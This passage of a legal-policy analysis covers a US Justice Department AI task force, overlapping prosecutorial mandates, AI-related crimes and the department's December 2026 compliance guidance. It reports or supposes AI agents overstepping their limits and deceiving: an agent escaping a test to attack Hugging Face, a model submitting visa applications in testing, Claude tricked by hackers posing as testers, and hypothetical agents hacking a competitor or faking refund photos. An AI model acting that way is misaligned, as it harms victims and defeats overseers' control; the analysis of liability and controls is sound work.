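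It might also lead to advice that the administration doesn't want. Prosecutors who repeatedly find gaps in the law tend to ask for new criminal offenses or record-keeping duties, which companies may well consider excessive. GeekWeek does not identify who will receive the advice. The White House Force is an obvious candidate, since it is reviewing existing law and must report to the President in February.

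### Overlap with the fraud division

GeekWeek lists handling overlapping jurisdiction as another function. The Polish phrase refers to different "departments" and prosecutors' offices, and a *departament* can be either a section of a ministry or an American government department. GeekWeek probably meant the divisions of the Justice Department, because Woodward and Weiss have no authority to settle a dispute between, say, the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission.

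The department already had plenty of internal overlap, and Blanche had recently added to it. On 7 April 2026, as acting Attorney General, he created the National Fraud Enforcement Division. Its "core mission", according to Mondaq's *DOJ Establishes the National Fraud Enforcement Division*, is to investigate and prosecute people who "steal or fraudulently misuse taxpayer dollars". By then, Trump had also ordered a separate Task Force To Eliminate Fraud to be created.

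The new division's scope soon grew beyond government money. Latham & Watkins' *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Sweeping Enforcement Priorities* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 August that set five priority areas: public trust and financial integrity, healthcare, internal revenue, global trade and commerce, and corporate misconduct. Five days later the department issued a final rule that moved several fraud functions from the Criminal Division to the new one. *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Is Open for Business*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the rule also specified which work the older divisions would keep. On 24 August the division opened a National Fraud Detection Center, where several agencies are to share data.

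In November, Blanche promised to prosecute people who use AI to break the law, "including by maliciously targeting American taxpayers". The press release also put fraud by individuals and companies within the task force's remit. Because the department defined the fraud division by the type of crime and the task force by the use of AI, fraud committed with AI falls under both.

A chain of clinics might use an AI billing agent that charges Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for treatments nobody received. The fraud division could claim the case because healthcare is one of its priorities, and the local US attorney could claim it because the clinics are in their district. The Civil Division could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The Justice task force would have an interest because an AI agent did the billing.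 If the agent also took patients' details from another hospital's computers, the Criminal Division's hacking specialists would want to be involved.

In Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, lawyers at Gibson Dunn warn that overlapping mandates could lead to parallel investigations and to disagreement between teams of prosecutors. They were writing about the fraud division, but AI cases seem especially prone to such disagreement. One team might conclude that the clinics' managers let the agent overbill because it was profitable, while another concludes that the overbilling was an unintentional software failure that the company reported as soon as it was found. The company would have to answer two sets of subpoenas for the same computer logs without knowing which view will prevail.

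The Gibson Dunn lawyers expected these problems even after the department had issued a formal rule on who does what. A task force has less authority than a formal rule. It can arrange a meeting, propose a lead office and ask the others to stand back, and if they refuse, Weiss can ask the Deputy Attorney General to decide. This should be enough for most disputes, because few officials want to take one to the department's second in command. It would work less well if the task force wanted the best cases for itself, since it would then be competing with the other offices.

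### Taking over the AI Litigation Task Force

The Justice task force also absorbed the group that Bondi created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. GeekWeek reports that the group's duties, employees, records and current work move to the new task force.

This probably changes little in the courts, because the United States is the party to the Colorado case whichever task force its lawyers belong to. Many of the "employees" may have stayed in the same posts. The Justice Department described the January group's members as representatives of other offices, and such representatives would normally keep their ordinary jobs.

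The merger fits poorly with Trump's order of December 2025, which made challenges to state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility". The lawyers who do that work now belong to a group with half a dozen other responsibilities. An Attorney General can't amend an executive order, so either Trump approved the change or the department thinks a team inside the larger group satisfies him. A lawsuit over this seems unlikely to succeed, because executive orders rarely give outsiders enforceable rights.

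The order's instruction to consult four White House advisers is more important. That instruction presumably passed to the Justice task force with the rest of the January group's duties, unless Trump has withdrawn it. Woodward and Weiss would then have to consult the four advisers about state laws and deal with Clayton's group about everything else.

The merger also gives the same two officials some conflicting jobs. The department took xAI's side in court three times in 2026, and Woodward publicly defended one of those filings. If prosecutors suspected xAI of fraud, they would now have to coordinate with a group that Woodward helps lead. He could step aside from that case, and large law offices routinely handle such conflicts, but the January group never faced the problem because it had no part in prosecutions.

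### The main link

According to Dille, the Justice task force will serve as the department's "main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force". GeekWeek calls the task force the *główny łącznik* between the two, which could equally mean "main liaison". The two reports agree so closely that the department must have used a similar phrase itself, perhaps "primary liaison". "Main link" is best read as a reporter's summary, not a legal term.

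Blanche said in the press release that the task force "will facilitate our partnership with SI Force Chair Jay Clayton". Partners are normally equals, so the word doesn't suggest that Clayton can direct the department's work. It doesn't rule this out either, because press releases often use friendly language.

Clayton is an unusual partner for prosecutors. As Director of National Intelligence, he already deals with the department because he oversees the intelligence community, which includes the FBI. His role at the White House Force is much wider. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The partnership could therefore cover anything from Chinese hacking to the wording of an AI liability bill.

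The arrangement makes Woodward and Weiss responsible for a single channel between the Justice Department and the White House Force. Before November, a member of the Force who wanted to know how prosecutors would treat an AI incident might have asked the Criminal Division, the National Security Division and the Attorney General's office, and received three different answers. A US attorney who thinks a case has consequences for national AI policy can also tell Woodward and Weiss and leave them to inform Clayton. This is an improvement, especially if Blanche has no seat on the White House Force.

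The word "main" leaves room for other links. The FBI can still brief Clayton on foreign spies, as it did before, the four advisers can still raise state laws, and Blanche can still make contact by telephone.

Neither Blanche's statement nor Dille's summary specifies what information should pass through the link. The most sensitive material on the White House side will be the reports of breaches and misbehaving models that Emil Michael, one of the Force's four leaders, wants AI companies to submit. An official who sees these reports as safety data may readily pass them to a prosecutor, who may read them as admissions of wrongdoing. Companies would want to know about this possibility before they report anything.

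Grand jury secrecy generally prevents prosecutors from telling policy officials what witnesses have said. An exception allows prosecutors to share foreign intelligence with intelligence and national security officials who need it for their work. Clayton could receive such material as Director of National Intelligence, but it is less clear that he could use it to chair a discussion of AI policy.

It is also unclear whether the White House Force can ask for a prosecution. In October its leaders dealt with an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while still in testing. If something similar happened now, they could send the facts to Woodward and Weiss, as any agency or private citizen can report a suspected crime, and the department could decline to act. Asking the department to open or drop a case is different, because for decades after Watergate, administrations of both parties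 let only a few senior officials discuss particular cases with it, to protect prosecutors from political pressure. Neither Blanche nor Dille said whether such limits apply to the main link.

The descriptions of the November arrangement name the people at each end of the link but, unlike Bondi's January memorandum, don't specify a subject or a duty to consult. Even if Clayton and the other leaders of the White House Force could only refer cases, not request them, Woodward and Weiss would find it hard to treat their referrals like any other tip, because those leaders report directly to the President.

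## The two stated aims: stopping unlawful misuse and supporting innovation

When the Justice Department announced its task force, Woodward promised that it would "promote innovation and prevent the misuse of Super Intelligence", J News Network reported, but he didn't define either aim. The officials quoted in the announcement used "misuse" loosely for three problems that involve different laws and different suspects.

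### What "misuse" covers

The department wants to "safeguard critical super intelligence technologies", so misuse includes smuggling American models, chips and designs or stealing them from AI companies.

Misuse also includes crimes committed with AI, such as cloning a voice to cheat a pensioner. In such cases the AI works as the criminal intends, and the victim is usually someone outside the AI industry.

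Weiss also included AI that goes wrong on its own when he called for controls "so that SI technology behaves as intended". An AI agent that exceeds its limits can do serious damage even if nobody intended to commit a crime. The company that built or ran it is the obvious suspect. The word "misuse" fits such cases poorly, because the people using the AI may have done nothing improper.

Congress has written very few crimes specifically for AI. One exception is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Otherwise prosecutors mostly rely on general laws:

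| Law | Example involving AI | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | An engineer copies chip designs to help a foreign government | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent |
| Trade-secret theft | An engineer takes the same designs to a start-up | The defendant knowingly took a secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, to enrich someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer |
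| Export controls | A trader ships AI chips to China under a false label | The defendant exported a controlled item without the necessary licence and knew that this was unlawful |
| Computer fraud | A hacker uses an AI tool to get into a bank | The defendant intentionally entered a computer, or a part of it, without authorisation and obtained information (other versions of the offence cover damage, fraud and extortion) |
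| Wire fraud | A gang clones voices to ask for bail money | The defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property through important lies, intended to defraud, and used electronic communications across state or national borders |
| False Claims Act | A clinic's AI agent overcharges Medicare | The defendant submitted or caused a false claim for federal money that mattered to the payment, and knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth |

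The False Claims Act is a civil law, and the other five are criminal. In AI cases, the defendant's state of mind will often be the hardest thing to prove.

### Stolen designs and smuggled chips

While secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. This is probably the clearest recent AI case connected to a foreign state. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, long before the Justice task force existed.

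Both sets of counts rested on the same files. For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would. Their evidence included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote about helping China's computing infrastructure catch up with the rest of the world. They didn't have to prove that the Chinese government had recruited him. Cases against a state's own hackers rarely reach a jury because the defendants stay in their own country.

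Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a defendant can argue that the victim's security was too lax. A developer that let hundreds of contractors download a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, might struggle to rebut that argument. If a company publishes the weights, trade-secret law no longer protects them.

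It is less clear what prosecutors could do about a rival that opens thousands of fake accounts and trains a cheap copy of a model on its answers. The answers aren't secret, since the developer sells them to anyone. A wire fraud charge might fit better, because the rival lied to open the accounts.

Smuggling cases don't depend on secrecy. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to prosecutors, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Prosecutors said they also falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and false papers are good evidence that a defendant knew the export was illegal.

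The department announced the plea on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. Hsu had no licence, so this doesn't excuse him, but it means the President can change what counts as this kind of misuse faster than prosecutors can finish a case.

The department has had a specialised team for such cases since 2023, when it formed a strike force with the Commerce Department. Its announcement, *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, quotes Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, on "adversaries trying to siphon off our most advanced technology". Woodward and Weiss can draw on that experience, and they will probably add to it by connecting these cases with the department's other AI work.

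### AI as a tool of crime

In June 2025 the department announced charges against five people in Illinois over $703 million in allegedly fraudulent Medicare claims. Two of them ran marketing companies in Pakistan, and the department presented the case as part of its work against transnational criminal organisations. The defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products, then sold the patients' details to laboratories and equipment suppliers that billed Medicare. When the department announced the charges, the government had seized about $45 million but had not yet convicted anyone.

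Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs, then used automated accounts to stream them billions of times. This earned him royalties that should have gone to musicians with real listeners. Prosecutors in Manhattan, in the office that Clayton later led, charged him in September 2024. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about $8 million.

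These two cases also predate the Justice task force, and prosecutors could charge both under existing criminal law. A fake recording of a patient's consent is a lie in the same way as a forged signature. Blanche said in December that AI can "introduce new ways in which criminal conduct can occur", according to the Department of Justice. In Smith's case, AI mainly provided scale. He spread the fake streams over a huge catalogue, which kept the figures for any one song from looking suspicious.

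The department also prosecutes people who lie about having AI. In April 2025 it charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with wire fraud and securities fraud. He allegedly told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. Because the app allegedly used hardly any AI, the case doesn't fit the usual meaning of AI misuse. Such prosecutions arguably help innovation too, because investors who fall for false claims have less money for companies whose products work.

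### Systems that misbehave

The government has a better chance under the False Claims Act when an AI system causes an unintended loss. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls the act the government's "principal civil fraud enforcement tool", and Bloomberg Law's *False Claims Act Enforcement in 2026 to Focus on DEI, AI Fraud* predicted that it would extend to AI-enabled misconduct.

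The act is useful here mainly because it covers recklessness as well as deliberate fraud. Suppose a hospital's billing software starts choosing more expensive treatment codes than patients' records support. If the hospital had no reason to suspect this, it isn't liable under the act, although it may have to repay the money. If managers left the software running after two warnings from auditors, the government could win without proving that anyone meant to cheat.

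A July 2025 settlement suggests how the act might apply to a product with hidden faults. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses and misrepresented how secure their software was. The settlement did not establish liability, and the case did not concern AI. But the government could make a similar argument against a developer that sells an agency an AI agent and says the agent obeys certain limits when the developer knows it ignores them.

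A former Illumina employee started that case. The act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so Woodward and Weiss won't decide which AI cases get filed. An engineer whose warnings led to no action would be a likely plaintiff.

However, the False Claims Act protects only federal money. It would be useless to a small firm whose files an AI agent had wiped.

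### An agent that breaks in unasked

Suppose a travel company rents an AI agent from a developer and tells it to find out what a competitor charges. The prices aren't online, so the agent guesses an employee's password, enters the competitor's network and copies the price list, though nobody told it to break in. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

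Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because the hacking statute punishes "whoever" breaks in, and in federal law that word means people, companies and similar bodies. They have to find a person or company with the necessary intent.

The travel company's employee who gave the instruction wanted prices and did not intend to enter the competitor's network. Even the version of the offence that covers accidental damage applies only to people who meant to get in. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he hadn't intended to harm them.

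Mondaq's *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* explains that a company can be criminally responsible for "the actions of its agents and employees". In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else, so the term doesn't include AI agents. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

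A company is therefore normally guilty only if a person committed the crime while working for it and at least partly for its benefit. Some courts have also combined what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). For example, one engineer might know that the agent guesses passwords, and another that it has access to the internet. Combining their knowledge can help prove what the company knew, but courts have been much more reluctant to combine separate employees' innocent thoughts into criminal intent.

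The department seems to accept most of this. Smalley reported that, in its December guidance, the department wrote that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability and that prosecutors will look at wilful participation and wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Managers who are merely careless or reckless don't meet that test.

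Small changes to the story could still produce a crime:

- The employee knows that the agent has broken into networks before and tells it to get the prices "by any means". A jury could infer that he wanted another break-in, and federal law punishes someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself.
- The developer suspects that its agents are breaking into networks and switches off the logs to avoid finding out. This begins to look like wilful blindness.
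- The travel company discovers the break-in and lets the agent carry on. The first entry was an accident, but the later ones are not.
- A manager realises where the price list came from and uses it anyway. If the list is a trade secret, knowingly keeping a stolen copy can be a crime too.
- Someone falsifies the agent's logs or lies to the FBI. Prosecutors could then charge obstruction or false statements without proving that anyone intended the break-in.

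The last of these would probably be the easiest to prove. In general, I expect prosecutors to have more success with what people did after the break-in than with the break-in itself.

Congress has made carelessness a crime in other fields. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a company can commit an offence by negligently letting pollutants into a river. An AI agent that opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant could therefore expose its owner to prosecution more easily than one that copied a competitor's database.

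The competitor can sue without the department's help, and in an ordinary negligence case the jury would ask whether the travel company or the developer took reasonable care. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. His advice that companies document their risk controls is sensible, but a memo that lists the ways an agent might escape also shows that the company foresaw them. Prickett (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that insurers already anticipate multimillion-dollar claims if people sue developers over what their AI does.

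### What supporting innovation means

The department can help AI companies by arguing against rules that burden them, challenging state laws and prosecuting people who steal from them.

The arguments against burdensome rules go back to the first task force. In her January memorandum, published by the Justice Department, Bondi quoted Trump's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The new task force, whose job includes advising on future regulation, continues this policy. If Congress considered a bill that made developers keep every agent's logs for five years, Woodward and Weiss might argue for one year, or for an exemption for small firms. Such advice often stays inside the government.

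Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* identifies Trump's complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules as the premise for challenging them. The complaint is plausible for a start-up that can't afford lawyers in every state, but less so for Google. Until Congress passes a national standard, a successful challenge to a state law leaves companies with fewer rules but doesn't make the remaining ones uniform.

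The challenges could also undermine the department's goal of stronger reporting. Weiss said in November that the department should "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response". Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota did not concern this law. If the department challenged it, it would be trying to remove one of the few existing reporting requirements.

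Protecting companies as victims is the least controversial form of support. Weiss spoke of protecting "all Americans and our business interests". A company that reports a theft gets help from investigators who can obtain search warrants, and a judge can keep its trade secrets out of the public record during a trial. A convicted thief may also have to pay restitution. However, in *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the main restitution statute doesn't cover the cost of a victim's own private investigation, which can be a large part of a company's expenses after a hack.

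### When the developer is both victim and suspect

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The hackers had tricked the model by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic was a victim, but its product did most of the hacking. The company closed the accounts and contacted the authorities, and there is no sign that it committed a crime. Still, investigators using its logs to trace the hackers would also see how long the attack went on before anyone at the company noticed.

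A company lawyer reading those logs might think of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 to keep quiet while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Uber was the hackers' victim, but it had to admit its part in the cover-up and cooperate to avoid prosecution.

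The department says that enforcement and innovation support each other. Weiss described the December guidance as a commitment to "balance innovation and sound governance", and Woodward said it would make the department's assessments predictable and so encourage companies to adopt AI safely. A company that takes care, finds a problem and reports it has a good argument for leniency. If managers know that an accident alone won't lead to an indictment, they should be more willing to use AI and to call the FBI when something goes wrong.

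Critics think the administration has already been too lenient. Smalley noted a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers against the administration's hands-off approach to regulation. Before that, in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The department's three filings in support of xAI give critics another reason to doubt that it would treat a favoured developer as a suspect.

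The department's answer works fairly well for individual prosecutions. Sullivan's case shows that prosecutors can treat a company as a victim of one crime and still pursue the people there who commit another. It works less well for accidents, because there may be no crime to prosecute if a developer skimps on testing and its agent shuts down a hospital's computers. A rule requiring better testing might prevent the harm, but the department's commitment to innovation gives it a reason to advise against such a rule. Woodward said he wanted to ensure that Americans "are not inadvertently victimized", but criminal law is poorly suited to that because it mostly punishes what people do on purpose. The hospital would have to rely on a private lawsuit after the harm.

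## The compliance guidance of 3 December 2026

The guidance on compliance programmes was the Justice task force's first public product and appeared four weeks after the department announced the group. A compliance programme is a company's internal rules, checks and reporting lines for preventing and detecting breaches of law. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the guidance as a memorandum to the head of every department component and to all US attorneys, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026).

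The cover page of the nine-page memorandum states that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations", Smalley reported. Companies don't have to adopt any particular technology, test or method of keeping records. Ignoring the guidance is not an offence, and can count against a company only if prosecutors investigate it for something else and have to decide how to treat it.

### How a compliance programme affects a case

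A company can be guilty of a crime committed by one employee, even if he broke its rules. Prosecutors could therefore charge a great many companies, but they have wide discretion not to. Under the Justice Manual, the department's internal rulebook, they should consider how good the company's compliance programme was both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is the general guide to judging this. Prosecutors use their assessment to decide the form of the case, the penalty and any duties the company must accept afterwards.

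Prosecutors can resolve a case by declining to prosecute, signing an agreement that spares the company as long as it keeps to the terms, or insisting on a conviction. A single policy dated 10 March 2026 now governs this choice in every corporate criminal case except antitrust. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. A good compliance programme helps because a company has to find misconduct before it can report it.

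The policy replaced the ones individual US attorneys had written, but prosecutors keep their discretion over companies that don't qualify, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that prosecutors in the new fraud division should follow department-wide policies too. So in principle, a company should get the same terms whichever office ends up handling its case.

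Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme takes three points off a convicted company's culpability score, which starts at 5. The judge multiplies a base fine by a figure that depends on the final score. A score of 5 gives a multiplier between 1 and 2, and a score of 2 gives one between 0.4 and 0.8. If the base fine is $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

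In 2022 the US Sentencing Commission reported that judges had given this discount to only 11 of the nearly 5,000 organisations they had sentenced since 1992. This is probably partly because companies with good programmes seldom reach sentencing. A programme matters much more when prosecutors are deciding whether to bring charges.

According to Faegre Drinker (2026), improvements made after the offence also affect penalty reductions and whether the company needs a monitor. A monitor is an outsider who checks the company's compliance, usually for several years and at the company's expense.

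### What prosecutors are to ask about AI

Blanche wrote, "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." Delegating work to an AI system doesn't protect a company whose staff took part in a crime with the required state of mind, but bad controls don't necessarily prove that state of mind. In a footnote, Robinson notes an exception for laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run programmes against money laundering. If a bank wilfully leaves this work to an AI system it knows is useless, the bad programme could itself be an offence.

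A crime does not prove that a company's compliance programme was bad. Prosecutors may give credit to a company that devoted suitable attention and resources to AI but still failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it found the problem early enough to fix and report it.

From Robinson's and Smalley's accounts, prosecutors will want to know:

- what the company allowed the AI to do, and who was responsible for overseeing it;
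- whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks of that particular work;
- what tools the company uses to track and reduce risks;
- how managers hear about incidents and what they do next;
- whether the company's leaders seem to understand the risks;
- whether the records give a reliable account of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the AI did;
- whether someone independent could reconstruct an agent's actions across the company's systems and those of other firms;
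- whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The questions about records are likely to cause the most work. An AI agent may read an email, consult a supplier's database, change a price and place an order within seconds, leaving traces with four different companies. An investigator who has only the order can't tell whether a manager asked for the price change or the agent made it on its own. Because the case against the company depends on what people knew, missing records could hurt the company as much as the prosecution.

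Blanche singled out "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI model's supplier doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital has good reason to keep patients' details off a supplier's servers, but deleting its own records too would be much harder to defend. It can still log an AI agent's actions on its own machines, and a prosecutor would presumably expect it to set up that logging before letting the agent bill Medicare.

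### What changed from the 2024 guidance

The department first published its general guidance in 2017 for prosecutors in the Criminal Division, but companies also use it to predict how prosecutors would judge them (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). The Criminal Division added questions about AI on 23 September 2024, under President Biden. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* noted that the department continued to stress the guidance after Trump returned to office. Blanche's memorandum supplements the guidance.

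Much of the December guidance was already in place in 2024. Prosecutors were to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of AI, trained its staff and kept the technology to its intended purposes. They were also to ask how it guarded against misuse by insiders, and what "baseline of human decision-making" it used to assess the AI. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) identified the extent of human involvement as a subject for settlement negotiations. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* reported that Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, said the questions covered companies' use of AI "both in their business and in their compliance programs". A bank that uses AI to look for money laundering therefore has to show that this AI works too.

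The promise of credit for programmes that fail also predates the 2026 guidance. In 2024 it applied to programmes that devoted "appropriate attention and resources to high-risk transactions". Blanche kept most of the sentence but replaced the reference to transactions with "SI".

Blanche's clearest addition concerns delegation. The 2024 questions mostly treat AI as a tool whose results people should check. Blanche also considered systems that act on their own, and he told prosecutors that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'" don't by themselves make a programme effective. This seems right. A company can easily instruct an agent to obey all laws, but the instruction has no effect if the agent disregards it. Permissions are more useful, but an agent that is allowed to email suppliers can lie to them without exceeding its permissions.

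The attention to AI records is also new, though it has a precedent. In March 2023 the department added questions about employees who do business on messaging apps that delete their messages. Zero data retention creates much the same problem for investigators, except that the missing messages may be ones an AI system wrote.

Blanche also extended the guidance to more prosecutors. A US attorney in Ohio with a fraud case against a trucking firm now has the same AI questions to ask as a specialist in Washington. The questions apply to ordinary software as well as the most powerful models, because the memorandum uses the broad statutory definition of AI. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) described super intelligence as the department's term for "advanced AI". A trucking firm that took this literally might wrongly conclude that its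 route-planning program wasn't covered.

### Limits, monitoring and testing

In the Department of Justice press release, Weiss said companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

Scoping an agent's authority means deciding in advance what it may do and building those limits into the systems around it. A company might let an agent spend up to $5,000, buy only from approved suppliers and read the stock records without changing them. The payment system should enforce the spending limit so that the agent can't override it. Such limits restrict the damage an agent can do, but they don't stop it from misbehaving within them.

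Monitoring is meant to catch that. Weiss spoke of monitoring "impact", so storing logs that nobody reads wouldn't be enough. The company has to watch what happens to money, data and other people's systems, and somebody needs the power to switch the agent off. An agent can place thousands of orders overnight, and a quarterly audit might not find the problem for three months. But constant monitoring produces false alarms, and employees who get fifty a day will soon ignore them.

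Independent testing is useful because the people who built or bought an agent usually want it to pass. An outside tester could give the agent an unreachable target to see whether it cheats, or send it a fraudulent invoice to see whether it pays. Weiss did not explain how independent a tester has to be. A separate team inside a large bank might qualify, but a firm that gets most of its income from the developer arguably shouldn't.

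The 2024 guidance already covered monitoring and testing. Weiss's version is stricter about timing and independence, but it comes from a press release. Prosecutors are still supposed to judge whether a company's controls were reasonable for its risks, so a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours doesn't need outside testers.

### A purchasing agent that cheats suppliers

Suppose a company that makes hospital beds uses an AI agent to order parts and claim refunds for damaged ones. The company tells the agent to obey the law and cut costs by 5%. Suppliers refund small claims if the customer sends a photograph, and the agent starts attaching fake pictures of broken wheels to claims for wheels that arrived intact.

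If nobody at the company knows, there is probably no crime, though the company would have to return the money. But in the second week a supplier complains to the purchasing manager, who sees that the pictures are fake. He says nothing because his bonus depends on costs, and he raises the agent's savings target. He has joined a fraud that benefits his employer, and prosecutors could charge both him and the company.

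**Without the controls**, the agent can claim any amount, and only the purchasing manager sees the refunds. No one tested the agent before it started work. The fraud lasts seven months and costs 90 suppliers $3 million, until one of them goes to the FBI. The company can no longer come forward first, so it has probably lost its best chance of avoiding prosecution under the March policy. It chose zero data retention and kept no logs of its own, so it can't rebut the manager when he blames the agent, or show that the directors were unaware. A prosecutor would see a programme whose only content was the words "obey the law". The company should expect criminal charges or a costly settlement, and perhaps a monitor.

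**With them.** Before the launch, outside testers set the agent an impossible savings target and caught it inventing a damage claim. The company then required a warehouse worker to confirm any claim above $200. Software checks smaller claims against the delivery records and alerts the compliance office, not the purchasing manager. The agent still gets 140 false claims through, averaging $150 each, before an alert on the ninth day. The compliance office stops the agent and uses the logs to trace the problem to the manager. The company repays the suppliers' $21,000, dismisses the manager and reports the matter to the department.

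Prosecutors should decline to charge this company unless they find an aggravating circumstance. The manager is in a worse position because, as Faegre Drinker points out, a company must disclose the facts about the individuals involved to get full credit for cooperating.

The outcome would be less certain if a supplier had called the FBI on the eighth day. The company's report might then be a "near miss", meeting most but not all of the conditions for a declination. The law firm Benesch wrote, after the department revised its policy, that near misses would usually lead to a three-year non-prosecution agreement. With only $21,000 at stake, prosecutors might well not pursue the matter.

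The controls didn't prevent the fraud, and the $200 threshold allowed it. But the controls kept the fraud small and gave the company something to report. Checking every claim by hand would have stopped the agent sooner, but the company would then have saved little by using the agent.

### The accord, incident reports and first reactions

Blanche cited the White House accord, the pledge that six AI companies signed in September, and called it informative. According to Smalley, the cited material calls for companies to maintain rigorous internal controls that keep the technology working as planned, and to find and fix problems quickly. This gives the voluntary pledge a modest legal use, because a prosecutor might compare a company's controls with what the signatories promised. That comparison would be fairer for a signatory such as OpenAI than for a company that did not sign.

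The press release mentions neither the accord nor the White House Force. Blanche referred in it only to "interagency partners". Smalley's account of the memorandum covers the accord but not the Force, even though the Justice task force is the main link to the Force.

The press release also does not mention incident reporting. The memorandum covers how managers respond to incidents and encourages companies to report their own possible crimes to the department. The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the White House Force would collect breaches and other safety problems, many of which involve no crime. A company's warning to the White House about a rogue agent may therefore not count as a voluntary disclosure to prosecutors.

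Reactions in the first two days came mainly from the trade press. Smalley read the guidance as a reminder of existing duties. Robinson, whose readers manage companies' electronic evidence, focused on the records and advised readers to watch how prosecutors treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy laws. That conflict could become serious for firms in Europe, where the law limits how long they may keep personal data. Robinson also expected people to watch whether the Justice task force revises the guidance, which Blanche allowed it to do when the technology changes.

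Blanche disclaimed any new obligations, so Compliance Week's headline about setting "the bar" went further than he did. He had already objected to making rules through prosecutions in an April 2025 memorandum on cryptocurrency, which he issued as Deputy Attorney General and which the Department of Justice lists under the title "Ending Regulation By Prosecution". But Compliance Week is probably right about the practical effect. Few company lawyers will advise a client to ignore questions that a prosecutor may ask, and many will turn Blanche's list into a checklist. Large companies can afford to work through it, and small ones have some protection because the general guidance tells prosecutors to take a company's size into account.

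## How enforcement and policy are divided between the two bodies

The White House Force mainly handles policy and the Justice task force mainly handles enforcement, because only the Justice Department can prosecute a federal crime. But each body also does some of the other's work, and one leader of the White House Force runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take AI companies to court.

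Neither body has statutory powers of its own, so both have to rely on powers that Congress gave to somebody else:

| Function | Who has the power by statute | Who has the job by charter, order or memorandum | What is not publicly settled |
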